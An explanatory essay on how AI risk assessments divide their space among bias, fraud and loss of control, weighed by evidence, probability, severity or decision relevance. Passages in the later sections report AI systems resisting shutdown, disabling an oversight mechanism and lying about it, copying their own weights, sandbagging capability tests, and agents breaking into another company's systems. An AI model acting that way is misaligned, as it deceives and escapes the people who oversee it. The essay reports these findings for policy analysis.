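# Weighting AI risks in a scientific assessment by evidence, probability, severity or relevance to decisions

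## What it means to give a risk space in a scientific assessment

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts review existing research for governments without recommending policies. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which was founded in 1988 to tell policymakers what scientists know, and do not know, about the climate. Artificial intelligence now has two assessments: the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the work of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). The people who write such reports cannot treat every risk at full length, so they must decide how many pages, which chapter headings and which places in the summary each risk gets. Together these make up a risk's space.

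A scientific assessment differs from an ordinary literature review in ways that affect how much space each topic gets. Kowarsch (2014), in *What are scientific assessments?*, names three central features. The writers aim to supply publicly available knowledge that bears on policy, they synthesise the research and judge how much confidence each finding deserves, and they take account of rival scientific views and disputed values. Kowarsch also reprints a comparison from an international assessment of agriculture, in which reviewers cover a topic exhaustively and leave their judgement hidden, while assessors need cover only enough to deal with the main range of uncertainty and must exercise judgement and flag it clearly. Assessors may therefore cut a topic to one paragraph, but they owe readers a reason.

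Governments usually commission these assessments. According to Kowarsch, the largest ones always have a political mandate, often take four to seven years and usually involve more than a hundred authors. Jonathan Lynn, the IPCC's head of communications, wrote in a paper for an expert meeting (IPCC, 2016) that governments request the report, set the rules and endorse the result, while scientists do the writing. Government representatives then edit the summary with the scientists who drafted it. Every change needs a consensus of the governments present and the scientists' agreement that it is accurate.

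Governments are also the first readers of the reports, but many others read them too. Painter (2015), in *The effectiveness of the IPCC communication*, interviewed 30 people, mostly in Britain, who used the climate reports in government, business, journalism, campaigning and universities. He found that journalists and campaign groups work mostly from the summaries.

### Why the pages run out

When the chemist Robert Watson wrote the opening chapter of the first climate assessment in 1990, he had instructions to keep it short. That first series came to about 1,000 pages. By 2022, as The Japan Times (2022) reported, the sixth had passed 10,000. This growth did not relieve the shortage of space, because hardly any minister will read that much. The extra length mostly moves the competition for space into the summary.

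Planners therefore allocate pages before writing begins. In October 2016 the governments in the climate panel adopted an outline for a report on 1.5°C of warming, due two years later. The IPCC's *Outline of the Special Report on the impacts of global warming* (2016) allots 15 pages to framing, 40 to ways of cutting emissions, 60 to the impacts of warming, 50 to the global response, and 20 to sustainable development, poverty and inequality. It allows up to ten pages for the summary and up to 225 for the whole report.

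Reports can exceed such budgets. The climate panel's synthesis reports, which combine several volumes, are supposed to have a main text of 30 to 50 pages and a summary of five to ten. The last one had a main text of 80 pages and a summary of 31. According to the IPCC (2025), experts who met in December 2024 to plan the next report kept the target for the main text because they thought a tight limit disciplines authors, but they considered the target for the summary unrealistic.

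The chapter list also limits how much space each topic gets. Climate scientists at the same meeting approved theirs line by line over the last two days, and the IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group Contribution* (2025) records one proposed title as "Abrupt changes, tipping points and high impact events in the Earth system". Governments later changed it, and the agreed title, published by the IPCC (2026), includes the phrase "low-likelihood high impact events". People understandably argue over such wording, because a heading secures a whole chapter for a topic years before anyone knows what the research will find, and even someone who reads only the contents page will see it.

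Most non-specialists read no further than the summary. Many of the users Painter interviewed found even that too long and asked for a summary of the summary. One group of climate scientists had produced something close to this, a two-page sheet of 19 headline statements. Readers also have little time. The United Nations (2026) released the UN Panel's first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the governments it was meant to inform were due to meet in Geneva.

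### Four choices, often taken for one

The attention a risk gets in an assessment depends on four choices that the writers can make independently, though people tend to talk about it as a single quantity.

People writing an assessment decide whether to include a risk, how long its section will be, where it appears in the summary, if at all, and how confidently to word their claims about it. Lynn explained that the climate panel can include a topic only if there is already a body of research on it, though other organizations may set a looser test. Painter advised that headline statements need not come from every chapter, and that what policymakers need to know should come before what is scientifically interesting. On that advice, a risk with a sixty-page chapter might be left out of the two-page sheet while one with a short section opens it.

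The second and fourth choices, a section's length and the confidence of its wording, cause the most confusion. A long section can consist of heavily qualified claims, and a short one of unqualified claims. There is some reason to expect this, since half a page may be enough where researchers agree, whereas a disagreement takes more room to explain properly. Shortening a section because its subject is uncertain counts the same doubt twice if the wording already conveys it. A reader who finds two pages of "may" and "might" after twenty pages on something else will probably conclude that the risk is minor, although nobody has written that or produced any evidence for it.

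The opposite fault is uniform hedging, using the same cautious wording for every risk, whatever researchers know about it. Writers who do this have not really made the fourth choice.

Deciding how much space to give each risk is not purely a matter of science. The US National Academies, which advise the American government, distinguish assessments of natural processes from assessments of impacts. Authors of the first kind try to avoid weighing benefits, costs and attitudes to risk, while authors of the second inevitably deal with value judgements and trade-offs. A report on the risks of AI belongs with the second kind. Its writers can decline to recommend policies, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) do in the latest Safety Report. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's members likewise describe their role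 as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Even so, a report's writers have to decide which harms get more pages than others.

### Six grounds for giving a risk more pages

Suppose a housing association wants to print a ten-page booklet on what can go wrong in a home, and the editor has to divide the pages between burst pipes and house fires. The figures below are invented.

The editor might begin with the files, which hold several hundred repair reports about pipes and only four about fires. The two risks differ in volume of evidence, which is the number of studies or recorded cases that bear on a risk. Strength of evidence is how well the studies support a claim about a risk, however many there are. Most of the pipe reports contain a tenant's guess at the cause, whereas investigators examined all four fires and traced each to its source. The evidence about causes is therefore stronger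 for fires, even though there are fewer reports. Strength applies to a particular claim and not to a risk as a whole, since the same pipe reports are poor evidence of why pipes burst but good evidence that they burst often.

Probability is the chance that a stated outcome occurs within a stated period and scenario. For example, a home might have a 2 in 100 chance of a burst pipe and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious fire in an ordinary year. Both chances would be far higher over thirty years, and the chance of a burst pipe would rise sharply in a harsh winter. Severity is how bad an outcome is if it occurs. A burst pipe might cause £2,000 of damage to ceilings and carpets. A serious fire might cause £100,000 of damage and can also kill people, a harm that money measures poorly.

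Expected harm is the sum of probability times severity over all possible outcomes. With a single outcome for each risk, the expected harm per home is 0.02 × £2,000, or £40 a year, for pipes and 0.001 × £100,000, or £100 a year, for fires. Fires rank higher, but the margin is too small to rely on. If a serious fire cost £30,000, its expected harm would drop to £30 and pipes would rank higher, even though fires would still be rarer and worse.

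The remaining criterion is decision relevance, the extent to which better information about a risk could change what a decision-maker does. Suppose every home already has a smoke alarm and tenants would do nothing differently after reading more about fires. A heating cable that reliably stops a pipe from freezing costs £60 a winter, more than the £40 it would save in an average home, so tenants sensibly go without. Now suppose an inspection would show that all the bursts happen in the one home in ten where the pipes run through an unheated loft. In those homes the yearly chance of a burst is 20 in 100 and the expected loss is £400. Their tenants would buy the cable and gain £340 each, an average of £34 across all homes. Economists call this average the value of information, meaning the expected gain from learning something before deciding, and it is a measure of decision relevance. The value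 of more information about fires is zero because tenants would not act on it, even though fires have the larger expected harm.

On these figures, pipes rank higher than fires on volume of evidence, probability and relevance to decisions, while fires rank higher on strength of evidence (at least about causes), severity and expected harm. An editor who wants to give more pages to the more important risk therefore still has to choose which of these criteria to use.

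### Three risks and a dilemma

The same grounds can be tested on three AI risks, which are bias, fraud and loss of control. Bias means that AI systems treat groups of people unequally or work worse for some of them. A program that ranks job applicants might, for instance, place women below men with the same record. Fraud is the use of AI for scams, impersonation and blackmail, as when a father gets a call in what sounds like his daughter's voice and sends money to a stranger. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For example, an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself, might copy itself onto computers its owner cannot reach and keep running after the owner has tried to shut it down.

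Bias and fraud involving AI are already happening. The UN Panel's members write that evidence is growing that poorly designed or tested AI systems contribute to discriminatory outcomes, and Bengio and colleagues describe the criminal use of AI-generated content as well documented. Scam victims usually find out that their money is gone, but a rejected applicant cannot tell from one rejection that a program is biased. Somebody has to compare the results for whole groups to detect the bias.

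Loss of control is largely a forecast. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Five months later the United Nations panel reported that AI systems in laboratory settings had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that cases of agents violating instructions were accumulating. Such conduct might lead to a loss of control but is not itself one, and to study that outcome researchers still have to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theoretical argument. The three risks are useful together because they differ in the kind of evidence available. If all of them had long records of the same kind, many ways of dividing the pages would probably give much the same answer.

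The mixture also brings in what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, and it takes time to collect and weigh evidence about their effects. According to Bengio and colleagues, a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The UN Panel's members emphasize the danger of deciding too late. They write that policymakers need evidence to decide well, but that by the time it exists the moment for deciding may have passed. They consider the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and point to better testing, research into the inner workings of AI models, and monitoring of systems after release.

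The dilemma is usually described as a problem for governments, but people writing an assessment face a version of it too. They must decide how many pages to give bias, fraud and loss of control with the evidence they have, knowing that many readers will take the division as a sign of what to worry about. What should determine the length of each risk's section?

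## How the two international AI assessments chose their risks

The Safety Report came out in January 2025 and again in February 2026, and the UN Panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. Bengio helped lead all three, as chair of the Safety Report and co-chair of the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The three documents still differ in which risks they cover, at what length, and in the reasons given for the choice.

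### Thirteen risks in January 2025

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Bengio and a team of 96 experts, sorts the risks into three groups. Malicious use covers fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks. The malfunctions are unreliability, bias and loss of control. The systemic risks concern the labour market, the worldwide gap in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright.

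These thirteen sections fill 87 pages, counting from the first page of each section to the first page of the next, so any one figure may be off by a page. The section on the environment is the longest, at eleven pages. Loss of control has ten and bias has eight. Fraud shares a five-page section on fake content with deepfake pornography, child sexual abuse material and attacks on people's reputations.

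The experts limited the list to general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can do many kinds of task. They explained that it had advanced fastest and that its risks were less studied and understood. They left narrow AI, which does a single task, and autonomous weapons to other forums. This limit excludes more of the harm from bias than from the other two risks. A program that only ranks job applicants is narrow AI, and it can be biased but raises no real concern about loss of control. The experts gave biased hiring decisions as an example of the harms they were setting aside, although they did use some evidence about narrow systems.

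The experts do not explain how they chose risks within the assessment's scope. Their introduction lists six marks of a high-quality source, such as whether its writers discuss objections in good faith and point out the limits of their methods, but gives no comparable test for including a risk. Within days of publication, Roel Dobbe, who studies AI safety at Delft University of Technology, objected in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that the experts had listed the risks without considering whether the list was complete or explaining how they had negotiated it.

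That criticism seems fair, and the page counts support it. The experts described scams and biased outputs as well-established harms and loss of control as hypothetical. They reported wide disagreement about how likely loss of control was within several years. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but wanted attention paid to it because it could be so severe. Ranking by volume of evidence or by probability would have put loss of control well behind bias, and ranking by severity would have put it far ahead. The page counts, ten against eight, fit neither ranking. Probably nobody ranked the risks, and each section grew to the length its writers needed.

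Dobbe also objected that a classification can hide a risk. Engineers in his field treat safety as a property of a whole system of people, organisations and machines, so a component can work perfectly and still do harm. He gives the example of accurate facial recognition used by someone who wants to marginalise a group. The experts had classified bias as a malfunction, but this technology is not malfunctioning, and its use does not match any of their four malicious uses. Dobbe later informally reviewed the second edition, whose writers said much more about their scope.

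### Eight risks in February 2026

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues cut the list to eight risks and the pages on them from 87 to 51. They chose to concentrate on "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In a footnote they acknowledge that the first edition had also covered issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Those four topics had taken up 29 of the 87 pages. They also dropped the sections on market concentration and the gap in AI research. They added seven pages on one new topic, risks to human autonomy, such as the weakening of critical thinking in people who rely on AI.

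Fraud kept its five pages, in a section on AI-generated content and criminal activity, and bias has no section. The section on loss of control went from ten pages to eight, but its share of the pages on risks rose from roughly a ninth to nearly a sixth because the chapter shrank by a larger proportion. It is now the longest section on any risk.

Bengio and colleagues justify the change partly by arguing that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. In his foreword, Bengio adds that careful analysis can be especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower scope lets the Safety Report complement other work, including that of the UN Panel. The writers also cite their mandate. In the Bletchley Declaration, issued after the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, governments stressed the safety risks of the most advanced systems, including misuse,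 loss of control and cyberattacks, and recognised fairness, privacy and human rights as broader concerns.

Giving the most space to the subjects people understand least reverses the usual practice of assessments. The climate panel understandably insists on an existing body of research, since experts cannot synthesise research that does not exist. The argument for doing the reverse is that readers gain most from expert analysis where they know least. This comes close to weighting by decision relevance, provided that learning more could change what readers do. It also fits how Bengio and colleagues divided their pages among the risks they kept. Loss of control, for which they rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory, has the most pages, and fraud is among the risks with the fewest.

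This reasoning cannot explain why the 2026 report kept fraud and dropped bias. In 2025 the experts listed scams and biased outputs together among a few established harms, and said that no combination of techniques could fully resolve them. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues named harms from AI-generated media as an example of a risk with robust empirical evidence. If poor understanding had been the criterion for including a risk, the 2026 report should have dropped fraud as well.

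Keeping fraud while dropping bias could be defended in two ways. One is that fraud still needs study, because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, scams and blackmail are well documented but systematic data on how common and serious they are remains limited. But bias also needs more study, since researchers had recently uncovered subtler forms of it, according to the first edition. A more promising defence is that better systems produce more convincing fakes, while bias does not obviously get worse as systems improve. However, Bengio and colleagues do not make this argument when they explain their scope, and copying a voice convincingly may not need the most capable model. They kept misuse and control and dropped fairness and privacy, a division that follows the Bletchley Declaration much more closely than the state of the evidence, so the mandate probably explains most of the choice.

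In the Safety Report's executive summary, Bengio and colleagues give a different principle. They write that governments started the report because a clear understanding of the risks will allow institutions to act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". So they would like institutions to distribute their efforts by something like expected harm, while they distribute pages by uncertainty. The two are compatible, just as a doctor may spend most of an appointment on an ambiguous scan and still set a broken arm first. But the page counts can mislead a reader who takes them as a guide to action. A minister who divided a budget in proportion to the eight pages on loss of control, five on a group of crimes that includes fraud and none on bias would be responding in large part to how little researchers know.

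Some governments wanted a wider view of AI safety. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister whose country was about to host the next summit, wrote in his foreword that AI safety is closely tied to inclusion for India and other developing countries. The edition he was introducing had dropped the previous sections on bias and on unequal access to AI research.

### Forty members and six weeks

The UN Panel has 40 members from 37 countries, who took up their posts in February 2026. At the United Nations briefing on 1 July, Ressa said that they had written their report in about a month and a half. The Panel's remit is wider than the Safety Report's because it covers the opportunities of AI as well as its risks, but its report has only 36 pages of main text. The Panel arranged its findings in seven domains: AI science, applications in society, the economy, security and the environment, human rights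 and democracy, culture and child safety, and governance.

None of these domains corresponds to a single risk, so bias, fraud and loss of control have no page allotments to compare, and the passages on them are scattered through the text. The members mention bias on five pages, mostly in a sentence or two. They write that biased AI can lead to discrimination, which is illegal in most jurisdictions, and that the victims are often children, women and racial minorities. They also name bias, along with deception and loss of control, as a leading problem of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They mention fraud in the ordinary sense twice, in a list of malicious uses and in a remark that a scam in East Africa might run on mobile money in local languages. They discuss impersonation for a full page, but only that of politicians before elections. Loss of control has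 its own entry in the section on AI agents, and the members return to it when they discuss deception, security and governance.

The difference is sharper in the United Nations report's executive summary, which is all that many readers will read. The members spend most of a paragraph on AI systems that violate instructions and on the lack of reliable methods for keeping control. They mention fraud once, and they do not mention biased or discriminatory systems, unless one counts a remark that performance remains weaker in some languages and cultures.

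That definition concerns how the members read evidence, not how many pages each subject should get. On page allocation, they say only that they cover "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. They do not define "pressing", which could mean severe, likely, or soon requiring a decision from governments.

An exchange at the launch suggests that relevance to decisions influenced the choice of risks. A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role, but that its members knew of such issues, which had "motivated the directions we have taken". If the questions facing governments guided its choice of subjects, the Panel was loosely applying decision relevance. Nobody seems to have worked out for each risk whether better information would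 change a decision. If they had, they would surely have mentioned fraud more than twice, because many police forces, banks and regulators could act on the information.

The need for agreement was a second filter. Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because all 40 members had to accept it and the most contested findings needed the most evidence. This resembles a test of strength of evidence, but it applies to individual claims, so a topic full of weakly supported claims might still fill several pages. With six weeks for the writing, the expertise and persistence of individual members may also have influenced the selection more than any principle did.

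The members' list of evidence gaps confirms that they did not share the Safety Report's reasoning. They name seven areas, as examples, in which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- productivity and the wider economy
- the labour market
- chemical and biological misuse
- the environment
- the global supply chain for AI
- the effectiveness of governance instruments
- the effects of AI on individuals and societies

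The subjects on the list of gaps would have received more space if most of it had gone to what is least understood. Environmental impacts get one bullet point in the findings, even though the section has "environmental" in its title. None of the three risks is on the list, although the evidence on loss of control is surely no stronger than the evidence on jobs.

Military uses are missing for another reason. The General Assembly resolution that created the Panel limits it to the non-military domain, and the members read this as also excluding chemical and biological misuse where it has a military side. The first Safety Report had already left autonomous weapons to other forums. Both documents therefore contain almost nothing about these weapons, and readers can't infer from this how dangerous the weapons are.

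At the launch, Bengio defended a strict separation between what is true and what people want, and warned that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". This is a good reason for the Panel to avoid recommendations, but it doesn't fully apply to the choice of subjects, which itself involves value judgements.

### What became of bias

The Safety Report's writers dropped bias partly because they expected the UN Panel to take it up. The three documents now compare as follows.

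| | Bias | Fraud | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, January 2025 | 8 pages | 5 pages, shared with other fake content | 10 pages |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | No section | 5 pages, shared with other criminal uses | 8 pages |
| UN Panel, July 2026 | Short passages on five pages | Two brief mentions, and a page on faked politicians | Several passages, one under its own name |

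So far the arrangement has reduced coverage of bias from eight pages and a paragraph in the summary to a few scattered sentences. The environment, which had the longest section in 2025, is now covered about as poorly, and copyright is mentioned only in passing. Fraud has lost no coverage, because the Safety Report kept it. The Safety Report also kept loss of control, which both bodies now cover.

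The one exception is the gap between languages, which the Panel's members discuss at length and which counts as bias if bias includes systems that work worse for some groups. More than 7,000 languages are spoken worldwide, and AI developers build and optimise their models for a small fraction of them. The members give an example from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. One machine translation turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. The members say much less about people whom a system treats unequally in a language it handles well, such as the rejected job applicant.

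The timing made a limited result likely. Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2025 and published in February 2026, the month the Panel's members took up their posts, so they were leaving room for an assessment that nobody had begun to write. The two groups could have coordinated afterwards, since Bengio leads both and two senior advisers to the Safety Report, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sit on the Panel. Instead, the Panel's members cited the Safety Report as a source on alignment problems and covered some of the same topics.

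The Panel's next choice repeated the pattern. In July its members had said they would issue thematic briefs on pressing issues as they arose, and had suggested the environment, child safety, governance instruments and sectors such as financial markets and the courts. Ressa mentioned a big discussion about a brief on children. The first brief, published in September, was about loss of control. Its case study was an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

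Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, asked why the Panel had started with this incident rather than another. They argue that its members treated a failure of corporate oversight as a fault in the model, and so passed over established remedies such as holding companies liable. They also object that the Panel is not open about how it works. Their description of loss of control as an abstract risk is hard to accept here, because the agents did enter another company's systems. Their question about selection is stronger, because the subject was not among the Panel's own suggestions and the Safety Report had already devoted more pages to it than to any other risk.

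Responding to issues as they arise also tilts a panel's attention toward security and control. A break-in happens on a particular day and makes the news, while bias almost never does, because no single decision reveals it.

Eryk Salvaggio traces the cause to the Panel's definition of AI. His *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) compares official definitions since 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives". The Panel's members describe systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mention neither designers nor anyone's objectives. Salvaggio attributes this omission partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk, which he thinks directs attention to what a system can do and away from the people who build it.

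The attribution to Bengio is speculative, given that 40 people agreed on the text. Other statements by the members also cast doubt on it. Salvaggio quotes with approval their finding that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, and at the launch two weeks earlier Bengio had said that humans develop the technology under social rules and incentives. The objection still matters for bias, where a victim needs to know who is answerable. Salvaggio also notes that the Panel's case studies use large language models to illustrate harms and other kinds of system to illustrate benefits. Narrow AI therefore appears mainly in success stories, such as screening for eye disease, and its record of bias is left out for a second time.

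There is some justification for both assessments covering loss of control. About 30 countries nominate advisers to the Safety Report, while the Panel's report went to every government, including many with little expertise of their own. For those governments, the Panel's account may well be the first they read. The same argument applies equally to bias, which neither assessment covers at any length in its current edition. The United Nations (2026) has promised the Panel's first comprehensive report for 2027. Before then, the suggested brief on legal and judicial systems would give the Panel's members an obvious opportunity to examine how AI systems treat different groups of people.

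## Weighting by the evidence published

When the UN Panel's members plan their 2027 report, they could give each risk pages in proportion to the evidence published on it. Most scientists would probably think of this rule first, and the climate panel already applies a weak version of it by rejecting topics that lack a body of research.

### The case for following the evidence

Governments commission an assessment to learn what researchers have found. If the writers devote a long section to a risk that few people have studied, much of it has to rest on their own opinion, and a minister may not be able to tell which parts are judgement. Tying length to published work also prevents a panel member who privately believes that a danger is enormous from getting it more space than the published findings support.

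The rule also protects readers from false balance, the mistake of giving a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one equal space. Newspapers used to quote a sceptic beside a climatologist, and readers could reasonably conclude that scientists were evenly divided when they were not. A report with equally long sections on bias and loss of control may similarly lead readers to think, wrongly, that researchers have documented both equally well.

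*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) ranks AI risks by published evidence more clearly than any other source. It classes job losses, the amplification of bias and the concentration of power as "observable", and misaligned superintelligence and AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves as "speculative". El Louadi wants governments to deal with the observable risks first. He argues that attention to the speculative ones diverts money and lets the largest companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety. He is writing about regulation, not scientific assessments, but an assessment that adopted his ranking would surely give more space to bias than to loss of control.

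The sorting is difficult. El Louadi cites more than 300 million jobs "at risk" as evidence of job losses, but that figure is a forecast. So far, according to Bengio and colleagues, research in the United States and Denmark has found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment, though several other studies have found declining employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. El Louadi also argues that AI progress is yielding diminishing returns, citing annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the maximum score is 100, so the gains were bound to shrink as models approached it, however fast the models were improving.

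Other people have demanded evidence without ranking risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements of this kind from politicians, investors and academics. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on advanced AI models and said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had objected to the bill because they saw little scientific evidence that such models cause mass casualties. But Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, made the same complaint about discrimination by AI, and called action against it "a solution in search of a problem". The demand for evidence has therefore been used against risks at both of El Louadi's levels. Whether a risk meets it depends on how much evidence is required, and for which claim.

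### Ten weak studies and one good one

Anyone who applies the rule has to decide how to measure the evidence. Counting studies or cases is simple, but it can give ten weak studies more weight than one decisive study, even if readers learn no more from them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten surveys estimate the share of scam calls that use a cloned voice. Each has a random error of about 10 percentage points. All ten recruit volunteers through the same website, whose users get far more of these calls than other people do, so every estimate is also biased upward by about 15 points. Averaging the ten divides the random error by the square root of ten, to about 3 points, but leaves the bias unchanged. One survey of a representative sample, with a random error of 5 points and no such bias, would usually be much closer to the true share. A writer who allotted space by the number of studies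 would still give the ten biased surveys ten times as much space as the better one.

Something similar happens in AI research. Casper and colleagues cite a review of benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers run on AI models. The review found that many benchmarks meant to show whether a model is harmless mostly reflected how capable it was in general. Running more of them would increase the volume of evidence on safety but hardly strengthen it.

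The strength of the evidence is also a poor guide to length, because a question settled by strong evidence usually takes less space to cover than a disputed one. Strength is mainly useful for deciding how firmly to word a claim. A rule about length therefore has to rely mostly on the volume of evidence, which is the less informative of the two measures.

### What researchers have on the three risks

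Researchers have the most evidence on bias, and much of it comes from experiments that anyone with access to a model can repeat. They usually change one detail of the input and compare the results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, put names typical of different groups on the same résumés and had language models match them to job descriptions. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and women's names in 11%. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English without mentioning anyone's race. The models matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Developers can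 fairly easily train a model to stop making harmful statements about a group, as Casper and colleagues point out, but subtler associations like these survive the training.

Such experiments are strong evidence that models treat groups unequally, but much weaker evidence of how many real applicants have lost a job because of it. That number depends on which employers use which systems and how much weight they give the results.

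Many cases of AI-enabled fraud have been recorded, but there are few good statistics on it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development keeps a database of AI incidents, and Bengio and colleagues report that the monthly number involving AI-generated content has risen significantly since 2021. That number also includes deepfake pornography, and some of the rise may be due to greater interest from journalists. Experiments help to explain why the scams work. In one study, people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another, people who had a five-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, thought its text was written by a human 77% of the time.

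Most of the evidence on harm from fake content comes from incident databases, and few researchers have surveyed whole populations. According to Bengio and colleagues, people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-driven fraud because they are embarrassed or fear further harm, which also makes estimates of the money lost unreliable. Surveys can fill such gaps. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Researchers could ask similar questions about blackmail and voice scams.

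Most of the evidence on loss of control is about behaviour that might lead to it. In one laboratory study reviewed in the 2026 Safety Report, a model told to achieve its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. In the same study, a model copied to a new server what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

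Much of the reason for concern is theoretical. A system may learn a goal that happens to fit its training but not new circumstances. Researchers showed this on a small scale by training an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

The evidence is weakest on whether such behaviour would lead to an actual loss of control. Researchers designed many of these situations to provoke the behaviour, and the models typically failed in basic ways or got caught. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether the behaviour would become dangerous as systems improved. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which happened during a security evaluation, came too late for their review. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that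 many of OpenAI's agents had cooperated in the attack. A single incident adds little to the volume of evidence, but this one considerably strengthens the case that agents sometimes act against their developers' intentions and affect people outside the company. Claims about how probable it is that nobody could stop such agents, and what would happen then, still rest largely on argument.

Ranking by volume of evidence therefore puts bias first, fraud second and loss of control third. Ranking by strength gives much the same order if the claim is that the harm is already happening, although bias and fraud would be hard to separate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also describes discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud as daily harms, but notes that data on many AI risks are limited. This order is the reverse of the one in the 2026 Safety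 Report.

### Counting mentions

People who want a figure for each risk often turn to the AI Risk Repository, a database run by researchers at MIT and other institutions. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for documents that classify AI risks and sorted the entries in them into 24 categories. Their March 2026 version covers 1,725 entries from 74 documents, which they call frameworks. The categories below are the closest to the three test risks.

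| Category in the Repository | Closest test risk | Frameworks that mention it | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Bias | 63% | 6% |
| Unequal performance across groups | Bias | 16% | 1% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | Loss of control | 49% | 7% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Loss of control, in part | 26% | 5% |
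| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Fraud | 37% | 5% |

More frameworks mention bias than any other risk. Nearly half mention AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones, and only 37% mention fraud, although fraud has far more recorded cases. Even 37% overstates how many mention fraud, because the category includes students who cheat on their essays. But bias and the pursuit of conflicting goals each make up roughly 7% of entries.

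Neither column measures evidence. The writers of a framework can list a risk without having studied it. Slattery and colleagues also left out documents that deal with only one kind of risk, so more studies of biased hiring would not raise the figure for bias. They acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe each risk is. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI systems, criticizes the Repository for not showing how to measure any particular risk, calling it "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it".

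Slattery and colleagues adapted the Repository's categories from a list that Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, which labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated". Discrimination was labelled observed, and the use of AI for fraud only anticipated. Four years later, Bengio and colleagues described AI-enabled scams and blackmail as well documented. Writers who allocated pages by evidence in 2022 would have had good reason to say very little about fraud, shortly before cases began to accumulate.

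### Does the research follow the risk?

That example suggests the main objection to the rule, which one can set out as an argument with two premises and two conclusions:

1. The number of studies on a risk depends heavily on who pays for research, who can get the data and how easy the risk is to measure.
2. Those conditions have little to do with how much the risk matters.
3. So the number of studies mainly shows how much attention researchers have already paid to a risk.
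4. Writers who give out pages in proportion to studies therefore repeat past attention, and they may prolong it, because researchers and funders read assessments.

The first premise has good support. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Companies also decide what outsiders learn. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023. Researchers' own interests matter too. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers and found far more concern with how well systems perform than with users' rights or ethics.

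Field boundaries have a similar effect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that these boundaries influence what researchers read, whom they work with and whom governments consult. They add that people in AI safety often treat bias as marginal to their subject. That could help explain why an assessment of AI safety has no section on bias despite the large literature on it.

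The three test risks fit the premise quite well. A graduate student can test a model for bias with a few hundred résumés and a small budget. Studying fraud usually requires records from banks, police or victims, and studying agents that evade control may require a company's most advanced model and its internal logs. Because of these differences in access, a ranking by published evidence would probably put bias first, fraud second and loss of control third, even if all three risks mattered equally.

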